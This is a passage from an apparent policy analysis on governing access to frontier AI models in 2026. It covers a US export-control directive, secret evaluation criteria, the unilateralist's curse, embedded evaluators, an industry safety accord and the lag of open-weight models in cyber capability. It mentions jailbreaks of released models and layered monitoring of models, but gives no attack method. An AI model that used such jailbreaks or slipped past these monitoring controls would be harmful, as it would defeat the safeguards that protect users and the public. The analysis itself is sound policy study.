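None of these measures lets a government force a developer to release a model. They could help if a company is reckless, but not if it keeps a valuable model to itself for too long. Only the export-control directive covered use inside a company, and it did so clumsily. Rozenshtein notes that shutting out foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

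### Secret criteria

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. The White House announced on 3 August that it had met the deadline but would not reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework, which also covers confidentiality and the choice of trusted partners.

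Publishing a test of hacking skill could give attackers ideas and let developers train a model to score just below the threshold, which is a good reason to keep the tests secret. It is not a reason to withhold the names of the officials who decide, how long they may take or how a company can challenge them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called the secrecy "baffling", as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

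Secrecy also favours companies that officials choose to consult. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies joined a briefing on 4 August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that much of the industry still did not know which models the framework covered. Companies that know the rules can plan launches around them, which gives them an advantage over competitors that may learn the rules only when an official contacts them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview and that groups from both left and right want it to publish the framework.

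Open-source developers may have less to fear from the rules. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would exempt some of them from review. This makes sense if cheaper models are much weaker. But if one of those models did reach the threshold, the government would have failed to review an open release, the only kind that nobody can reverse.

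Congress has also struggled to get answers. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Commerce twelve questions about the Anthropic directive, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. In July, Kessler testified that other departments had not reviewed the directive and that a letter of this kind did not require such a review. Ordinary export licence applications do require one, so the bureau faced fewer checks when it took a model away from everyone than when it considers a single licence.

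### Leverage over a disfavoured company

The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it issued the directive. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models because Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its models in government work. Anthropic challenged that decision in court. Some observers saw the June directive as further punishment, as reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

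The evidence for this is substantial but not conclusive. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar capabilities. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. When access returned, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). That could mean much more than fixing a jailbreak.

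However, the warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and the government also restricted OpenAI's next model two weeks later. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argued that Anthropic had brought the directive on itself by calling its product a munition in its publicity. OpenAI's gentler treatment also has an innocent explanation. Fable was already public when officials learned of the jailbreak, so they could no longer ask for a delayed launch.

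Outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations is right without knowing what standard the government applied and whether it tested other companies' models against the same standard. Publishing the standard would protect an honest government as well as a disfavoured company, because officials could show that they had treated all companies alike.

Unpredictable intervention can also affect companies that have no dispute with the government. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer oppose Anthropic's ideas on regulation, but they called the June directive "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem" in a post quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. They expect developers to delay new models for fear of receiving a similar directive. By Patel's reasoning, such delays could be worse than losing a product, because a company that finds release risky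 can keep the model and use it to build the next one. Chatham House makes the related point that restrictions imposed just before release do not slow the development of stronger models.

### A government that is also a customer

In April the White House opposed wider access to Mythos, partly to protect its own use. A government that both uses a model and helps decide who else can use it has a conflict of interest. Chatham House reports that a national security directive of 5 June required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Officials were therefore claiming a say over everyone else's use of frontier models while rejecting developers' limits on the government's use.

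States legitimately keep some dangerous things, such as nuclear weapons, from their citizens. The June order also partly addresses the charge of hoarding by directing agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. When Commerce began restoring access to Mythos 5, the first outside users were US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

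But these users all depend on the government's approval. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described the danger of exclusive access and proposed giving legislators and other independent bodies the same capability as the executive branch, which the order does not do. The danger grows if the executive branch decides who gets a model and faces no limits on its own use. The NSA, for example, decides which models the order covers, uses the strongest ones and has a professional interest in keeping some software flaws unrepaired.

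### A statutory power to block releases

Anthropic agrees that developers should not have the final say. Two days before the directive, Amodei called for a law letting the government block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). After the directive, the company repeated that it wanted the government to have this power, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

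Anthropic (2026) described what this might look like in a policy framework published in June. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency could act if a developer failed to publish the required safety reports, if an outside evaluation was not independent or thorough enough, or if either the developer's assessment or the outside one found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

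Anthropic offers lawmakers several ways to prevent a government agency from abusing its power. The agency might have to persuade a court before imposing any remedy. In an emergency it could act temporarily, but the action would be reversed after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could get a fast review by a judge. Another option is to forbid the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk.

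Under rules like these, officials could still have acted quickly on the Amazon report if they believed a catastrophe was imminent. They would then have had to defend their evidence in court and explain why GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. But the ban on acting on the agency's own assessment goes too far. If a company and its evaluator both missed a danger that an intelligence agency had found, the regulator could do nothing until one of them changed its mind. Court review and equal treatment would already guard against most of the abuses the ban is meant to prevent.

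In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation that would regulate more of the companies' internal work. They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, the waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successor, and a government power to block dangerous training. He still opposes a general pause. The power to block training would let the government act before a dangerous model existed, whereas Just Security's proposal would let it act only when the developer wanted to sell the model.

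Critics see self-interest in these proposals. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. outofcontrol's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* had predicted in June that Anthropic would use the export-control episode to promote the licensing it already wanted. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, but the revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's framework would exempt most small developers. The outofcontrol post also calls on Congress to pass a law with clear standards and transparent procedures, under civilian control. Rozenshtein, who has no stake in Anthropic's plan, likewise concludes that Congress must set the standards if Washington wants to switch models on and off.

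A power to block training would make those standards more important. A company that can't release a model can still use and improve it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but one that can't train its next model may fall permanently behind within months. An administration with a grudge could therefore do far more damage with this power than Commerce did in June.

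## The case for shared rules and outside review

A court can stop a regulator that breaks its own rules, but it is much less help when a regulator follows the rules and still misjudges a model. A careful developer can make the same mistake. Supporters of shared rules therefore want several independent judgements behind each decision about access. Their best-known argument comes from philosophy and applies even if everyone involved is honest and wants the best for the world.

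### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five labs have equally dangerous models. Four keep theirs private and the fifth releases its own, so the public gets the capability anyway. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. Each member of a group can take an action that affects everybody, and each estimates whether the action would do good. The member with the most favourable estimate acts, whatever the others think. The larger the group, the more likely this estimate is too high.

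*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) introduces the idea with a similar problem in auctions, the "winner's curse". The winner of an auction may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

For example, suppose the true value of releasing a model is −1, on a scale where anything above 0 does more good than harm. Each of five labs estimates this value with a normally distributed random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A lab releases the model if its estimate is above 0, which requires an error greater than 1. The probability *p* of such an error is about 0.16.

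A single lab therefore releases the harmful model with probability *p* = 0.16. The probability that all five hold back is 0.84^5, or about 42%, so at least one releases it about 58% of the time. If the labs instead vote and respect the result, the model is released only if at least three of them make the mistake. The probability of that is 10*p*^3(1 − *p*)^2 + 5*p*^4(1 − *p*) + *p*^5, or about 3%. The voting rule prevents most of the harm even though no lab's judgment has improved.

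Labs could also reduce the problem without talking to each other. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each lab should ask how reliable its estimate would be if all the others disagreed, and set a higher bar for acting. In one version of their model, four agents should each act only if their estimate is above 1. With that bar, the chance that at least one of four labs releases the harmful model falls from about 50% to 9%. A release truly worth +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can often do this calculation, because they rarely have such numbers for real decisions.

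All these figures assume that the labs' errors are independent. But labs hire each other's staff, use many of the same tests and compete for the same customers, so they may all overlook the same danger. If half the variance in each lab's error were common to all five, at least one would release the harmful model about 41% of the time and a majority would favour release about 11% of the time. If the errors were identical, both figures would be 16% and voting would not reduce the risk. The possibility of shared errors is a good reason to include reviewers from outside the industry, who are less likely to make the same mistakes.

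The model also assumes that a release has the same value whoever makes it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 soon after Anthropic had withheld the similarly capable Mythos Preview, the more confident lab's decision determined public access, as the curse predicts. But OpenAI added filters, so the two companies weren't deciding on quite the same release, and nobody has shown that releasing GPT-5.5 did more harm than good.

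Some critics think the curse is overstated. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues against treating the curse as a flaw of collective action that affects any kind of agent. Agents who allow for their own fallibility, for example by applying the higher bar described above, suffer much less from it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone more broadly, and objects that people tend to cite the curse when they want to stop someone else from doing something.

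Bostrom and colleagues accept that dissidents have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the people with clearance to read them. But they say successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones. They also suggest that a vote could include the people an action would affect, as well as those able to take it. This would change the result considerably for AI, because a vote among five labs would leave out almost everyone at risk, along with any developer that had decided not to build such a model because it seemed too dangerous.

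Governments face the same problem, because if every lab obeyed its own country's law, the country that viewed a release most favourably would be the one to allow it. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety, and he credits the White House with steps towards a hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents. A hotline would let them compare evidence, but each could still allow a release without the other's agreement.

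### When anyone can block

If several parties each have a veto, the same arithmetic makes a beneficial release more likely to be blocked. Suppose a release is truly worth +1 and needs the consent of five reviewers, each with the same errors as the labs above. Each reviewer wrongly thinks the release harmful 16% of the time, so at least one blocks it 58% of the time. A majority vote would block it only 3% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the United Nations Security Council as an example, because any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution.

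Vetoes are very good at preventing harmful releases. All five reviewers would wrongly approve a release worth −1 only about once in 10,000 times. This protection may justify the lost benefits when a mistake is both catastrophic and permanent, as it could be if a developer published the weights of a model that can design viruses. It doesn't justify them for a filtered model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can withdraw the model if the reviewers were wrong.

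When one lab is well ahead of the others, nobody else can release an equal model, so the curse doesn't apply, but no peer can correct the lab either. It will release a model worth −1 by mistake 16% of the time, and withhold a model worth +1 just as often. Wrongly withholding a model is harder to notice because nobody sees the flaws that defenders would have repaired or the research that scientists would have done with it. The same applies to a lab's decision to use the model internally.

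If five outside reviewers judged as well as the lab, a majority vote among them could reduce the rate of either error to 3%. But outsiders usually see less of the evidence. If that doubled their typical error, each would be wrong 31% of the time and the majority 17% of the time, slightly worse than leaving the lab to decide alone. Adding reviewers therefore achieves little unless they can see the evidence.

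### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

Each lab now decides for itself what outsiders may see and which of them to trust. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI after June's export-control directive, distinguishes three groups that need access: governments, independent evaluators, and people who defend computer systems. It argues that treating access mainly as a matter of national security has harmed all three through fragmentation, exclusion and capture.

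Access is fragmented because Anthropic and OpenAI each designed their own tiers. Some security researchers don't know exactly what kind of access they have or how far they may test a model. Evaluators also have no agreed minimum level of access. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give them "appropriate access" but does not define the term. Two labs could therefore both say that an evaluator had examined their models, even if one had shared its training data and the other had only let the evaluator use its public service.

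The people excluded are mainly outside the United States, and they learned in June that they could lose access to a frontier model overnight. RUSI expects their governments to build their own models or rely more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If this shift continues, rules agreed between Washington and American labs will cover a shrinking share of the world's AI.

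RUSI is more worried about a government gaining control of the companies than about "capture" in the usual sense, where an industry gains control of its regulator. Each lab now negotiates with Washington on its own. A lab that the Pentagon has just declared a supply-chain risk can hardly refuse a request for "voluntary" access, while its competitors may agree because being a trusted partner helps them win contracts. Labs would still face this pressure under a common standard, but one that refused to go beyond the standard could point out that its competitors had accepted the same terms.

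This part of the argument gained support later in June, when OpenAI let officials approve each customer for the preview of GPT-5.6 despite disliking the process. If there had been a published standard for who qualifies, OpenAI could have cited it to dispute the officials' decisions.

RUSI considers "trusted partner" a political label that doesn't specify what the partner may do with a model. As a first step, it wants governments and labs to define levels of access using established principles of computer security, such as giving people only the access they need and only for as long as they need it. Under these principles, the June executive order would grant access only for as long as a government review needs, but RUSI could not determine whether a review needs 30 days or whether that was simply the period both sides would accept.

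### Who chooses the reviewers and what they see

Toh and Jain's proposal goes furthest towards a common standard. They would place each model in a tier based on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and a combination of its declared purpose and demonstrated safety. National AI safety institutes would check the developer's evidence and assign the tier. An international body would publish the criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes internet standards. The institutes could then keep a model out of the more open tiers, which would give them more power than any outside reviewer that American labs now let in.

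Under this scheme, a model goes into the strictest tier that any of its four ratings indicates, so any one rating can block wider access. If each rating had an independent 16% chance of wrongly indicating the strictest tier, about half of the models that belonged in a lower tier would end up in the strictest one. The ratings overlap, so the real figure would probably be smaller, but the institutes would still need a quick way to correct mistakes.

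Independent evaluators already exist, but they mostly examine finished models or a developer's documents from outside the company. Developers choose the private evaluators. The British and American governments staff their own testing institutes, but these depend largely on developers' cooperation. Evaluators can publish warnings but cannot enforce them. Anthropic released Fable 5 despite the UK AI Security Institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak.

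Evaluators embedded in a company see much more. In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company admit them to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun such work. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, now head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

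Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators are meant to examine this material on the public's behalf. Anthropic wants them to be experts in testing frontier models and to hold no shares in the company they evaluate. It has held early talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

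*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the evaluators may publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. But the company can remove non-public information from the evidence. For its November assessment of Anthropic's research speed, METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed information. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

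The newsletter writer SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that none of this amounts to real oversight, and mainly disputes METR's independence. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, which received the money from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

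Gyges also thinks METR, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, is too small and has too little authority. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors work for a government and a bank can't remove them, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

The objection about authority is hard to answer, and the one about size is also strong. According to Bot Mutiny, the November assessment used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. That was enough to study how fast Anthropic's research was going, but not nearly enough to watch everything the company did.

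METR's conduct since Gyges wrote in September counts against the charge that it would go easy on its friends. Brinsa reports that in November METR questioned Anthropic's account of its early-warning threshold and suggested that it would have been more informative to call the speed-up of Anthropic's research roughly twofold than less than twofold. Social ties may still affect what evaluators look for, and one critical review can't rule that out.

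The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends outside review to other companies. President Trump signed it on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee everyone involved.

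The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The companies have since agreed that each will form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee by the January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

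Each company will choose its own auditor, who may hope to be hired again. Accounting has the same problem. After the energy company Enron collapsed in a fraud its auditor had failed to stop, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies, and barred those auditors from selling their clients many other services. The accord has no equivalent of that board. The directors on the oversight committee could in principle overrule managers and stop a release, but they belong to the company whose decision they would be reviewing.

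The dispute over Fable 5 led to a proposal for another kind of shared rule, a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. In June, the White House and Anthropic had no agreed way to decide whether a jailbreak justified withdrawing a model. RUSI reports that they were discussing a framework for rating flaws in AI models around the time of that month's G7 summit. The proposal for a common scale came after Fable's return.

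Software security has had such a scale for years. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates a flaw from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker can use it and how much damage that would do. A scale for jailbreaks would also need to measure how many kinds of request the method works on and whether other public models would give the same help. By Anthropic's account, the Fable jailbreak would have scored low on both. But the scale would not have settled the dispute if Anthropic or the Commerce Department had done the scoring, because each had an interest in the result.

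A score can't stop a release by itself, but others can attach rules to it. The payment-card industry, for example, requires merchants to fix any flaw scoring 4.0 or higher that an outside scan finds. A regulator could require developers to withdraw a model only when a jailbreak scores above a published threshold. RUSI's worry about capture applies here too, because a scale that the White House and one lab work out privately may not suit other labs or countries.

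| Form of review | Who chooses the reviewers | What they see | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common tiers of access (proposed) | National AI safety institutes | The developer's evidence on purpose and safety, which they audit | They could limit who gets the model |
| Independent evaluators | The developer, or a government for its own institute | Models and documents the developer shares | No |
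| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Internal tools, data and staff | No |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | The developer | The company's safety controls | No |
| Jailbreak severity scale (proposed) | Not settled | Reports of jailbreaks | Only if a law or contract attaches a rule to the score |

### Cryptography in 1981

Researchers have tried voluntary review before, in cryptography. In the 1970s, university mathematicians began publishing code-making research that the NSA would have preferred to keep secret. An NSA employee warned an engineering society in 1977 that publishing such papers might break export law. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventors' patent applications, then withdrew both after protests.

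The NSA wanted a less hostile arrangement, and the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a study group. In 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes. If an author disagreed, a committee of five would advise both sides, but the author could still publish. The NSA's director would choose two of the members, and the president's science adviser would choose three from a list supplied by the National Academy of Sciences. George Davida, a member of the study group who had received one of the secrecy orders, dissented.

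The system worked tolerably while the NSA objected to few papers and authors lost some time at most by sending them in. It was much weaker when the NSA did object. In 1989 Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed to the NSA's request not to publish two encryption methods by its researcher Ralph Merkle. A reviewer passed a copy of the paper to John Gilmore, a campaigner for wider use of cryptography, who put it on the internet. One person who disagreed was enough to undo the decision, as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

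The arrangement also exposed researchers to a conflict of interest at the NSA, which both protects codes and breaks them. An author usually could not tell which aim was behind an objection. The advisory committee was meant to help with this, but most of its members came from outside the NSA only because the study group had insisted on a role for the National Academy. Today's labs face a similar choice about whether to send the agency their findings on cryptography, but they have no such committee.

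### Bird flu in 2011 and 2012

Reviewers had better access in the dispute over H5N1 influenza, but only after the experiments were done. By 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each made a version of this bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu spreads among people. After they submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, whose members the health secretary appoints, to read both in full.

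In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. It could only advise, but the journals held the papers back while they waited for the government to devise a way to give the details to scientists with a legitimate need. Two months later, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay, partly because no such system existed and officials could not set one up quickly.

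Kawaoka and Fouchier revised their papers, and the board reviewed them again in March 2012. This time it supported Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full within three months. The Dutch government had meanwhile required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his revised paper to an American journal, so he needed Dutch approval for work that the United States had already reviewed.

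The board changed its mind after seeing new information and clearer explanations, but its review still had some value, because the split vote showed the public how divided the experts were. Its original recommendation failed mainly because nobody had prepared for vetted access. AI companies are better prepared, since Anthropic and OpenAI already run programmes for approved users.

They have been slower to fix the timing of reviews. By the time the board saw the papers, the viruses were in laboratory freezers and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. The US government responded in March 2012 with a policy of reviewing certain federally funded research on dangerous pathogens much earlier. In AI, a review just before release also comes after staff have begun to use the model, possibly to build its successor. Embedded evaluators could examine the model sooner if the company lets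 them in before training ends.

Biologists have also restrained themselves. As Bostrom and colleagues recount, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and kept to the pause until attendees at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines in February 1975. Their pause involved the people able to do the work and had an obvious next step. Anthropic's present pause on general release involves one company, and no meeting is due at which its competitors will agree on common terms.

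### Competition law, delay and control of the reviewers

A vote among labs, the best solution in the worked example, might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and companies that jointly decide which of them may sell a product are limiting supply. Good motives may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard the case of a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price because, it said, cheap engineering would be unsafe. The court ruled that companies can't defend such an agreement by arguing that competition is dangerous.

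Labs could cooperate with less antitrust risk by agreeing on how to measure a danger and what evaluators must see, while each decides separately whether to release. Courts generally judge agreements on technical standards and test methods case by case, weighing their benefits against any harm to competition. The accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which would carry little legal risk if they kept to such subjects. The risk would be much higher if they discussed launch dates or which customers to refuse, and the president's signature does not exempt them from antitrust law.

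A government can give labs that coordinate more protection from antitrust claims. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies, and companies that follow the terms gain a defence against such claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 so that competing suppliers of medical equipment could coordinate during the pandemic. Congress could also let an independent body decide on access, so that labs would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement. Competition law is therefore a good argument against private coordination between labs, but a weaker one against public rules.

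Delay is a harder objection to answer. Standards bodies often take years, and even METR's eleven-week assessment took long enough for the field to change. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.5 months, it grows by nearly two-thirds in eleven weeks. A review that starts from scratch with each new model will often describe a model that the lab has already replaced.

RUSI accepts that formal standards will lag behind and proposes that labs and governments agree now on what they will disclose, what triggers a review and what a trusted partner must show, then settle the details later. Keeping reviewers inside a company would also save time, since they would already know its systems when a new model arrived. These steps should work for routine releases, but in an emergency someone would still have to act first and justify the action afterwards.

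Reviewers can also lose their independence gradually. The labs employ most of the people who understand frontier models, and an evaluator who offends a lab may lose access to its models and the chance of a job there. Large companies could also help write criteria that only they can afford to meet. As one remedy, all the labs could pay into a common fund that a public body would use to hire evaluators and assign them to companies. A lab could then not choose its reviewers or dismiss them for an unwelcome report. Publishing dissenting opinions would also help, as the biosecurity board's 12–6 vote did.

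A single powerful review body's mistakes would affect every lab at once. The worked example supports relying on a majority only when its members' errors are largely independent, and evaluators who use the same tests may all miss the same thing. Labs could follow one standard for what evaluators see and how they report it, while having several teams judge the same model separately before comparing conclusions.

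## What withholding achieves and how long the advantage lasts

The benefit of withholding a model depends on how long attackers must wait for an equally capable one and how much defenders repair in the meantime. Even reviewers with full access to a lab would have to predict both. A long wait and quick repairs support the developers' case for withholding. If rivals catch up within weeks, or if repairs take years, withholding concentrates power and protects few people. The evidence comes mainly from two models, GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

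### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text a user gave it. The company worried that people would misuse it, for example to mass-produce spam or propaganda, so it first published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (OpenAI, 2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave researchers time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew. Four research organisations could study the full model before its release.

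Other groups soon built their own versions of GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five that had replicated it, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same design more than five times as large. Nobody had yet published a full-size copy, and some groups had adopted staged release for their own models. Then two master's students at Brown University published one before OpenAI released the original. As the unilateralist's curse predicts, the group most confident about release had decided for all the others. The students had no previous experience with language models and used about $50,000 worth of computing provided by Google. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that delaying a release works only if the model is hard to copy, and that researchers needed such models to build detectors for machine-written text.

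Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of OpenAI's partners, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. But when OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or actual cases.

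Withholding probably doesn't explain this result. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version public since August and 6.07 for the one public since May. If convincing machine-written text had been enough to cause serious harm in 2019, the smaller versions should have caused some of it. More likely, GPT-2 was too unreliable to be of much use to criminals. OpenAI suggested this when it wrote that misuse would become more likely as such models grew more reliable and coherent. It also admitted that it could not know of every threat, and it had no way to watch what people did with weights they had downloaded.

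OpenAI kept to its schedule even after others released larger models, because it wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that a field without historical examples of handling risky research has to create its own. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

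GPT-2 is a poor guide to Mythos Preview in two respects. Students could afford to copy GPT-2, but a frontier model in 2026 costs billions of dollars to train, so far fewer people could end Anthropic's advantage. Delay is also more useful to defenders in the case of Mythos Preview, because they can use the time to repair software flaws, whereas in 2019 they could do little in nine months about the public's tendency to believe well-written lies.

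### How soon others caught up

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to itself and its partners, but a rival released something similar about two weeks later. The table shows days since the announcement on 7 April 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Days since 7 April | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | 16 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | The public, with filters |
| 9 June | 63 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | The public, with filters |
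| 9 July | 93 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | The public, with filters |
| Mid-August | About 130 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Selected security partners at first |

The shortest interval, 16 days, makes the advantage look smaller than it was. In the simulated attack that Krikorian cited, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-5.5 did almost as well as Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. But the simulated network had no active defences, as The Decoder pointed out, so the test could not show which model would do better against a company actively defending its network.

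Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a clearer difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 than early comparisons had. Some of those comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Glasswing's partners received. Others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, including newer and harder ones, into a single index. Most of the tests measure how well a model can exploit a flaw. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

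On that trend, an ordinary frontier model would have reached GPT-5.5's level in late July and Mythos Preview's in early November. The two models were therefore about three and a half months apart in capability, although they launched only 16 days apart. The capability gap is uncertain because Epoch AI's 90% ranges overlap, at 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5.

A head start lasts until attackers can use an equal model without effective safeguards. Fable 5, a Mythos-class model that anyone can use, closed the remaining capability gap after 63 days, on 9 June. Because Fable 5 has filters, as GPT-5.5 does, the head start ended that day only if Fable's filters failed. Amazon reported a jailbreak within days, but Anthropic says it gave attackers nothing that other public models did not. Sixty-three days is therefore the shortest reasonable estimate of the head start.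 The release of an equally capable open-weight model would be a better end point, because users can remove its safeguards.

### The open-weight lag

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, measured how far open models trail closed ones by finding the older closed model that each new open one matched. The institute tested the models on 70 short security tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI (2026), the American testing body, also found that GLM-5.2's security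 skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

The lag is slightly longer in the newest measurement. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in security skills at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3. That is at the lower end of the six to nine months the Stimson Center quoted in the summer. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so the longer figure doesn't show that the lag has grown since July. It does suggest that open models are further behind in security than in general ability, where Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in May.

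Individual test results can give a very different impression. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test built on known flaws, beating both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Epoch AI considers CyberGym almost exhausted because the best models already score close to the highest achievable score. On the harder ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored below both American models.

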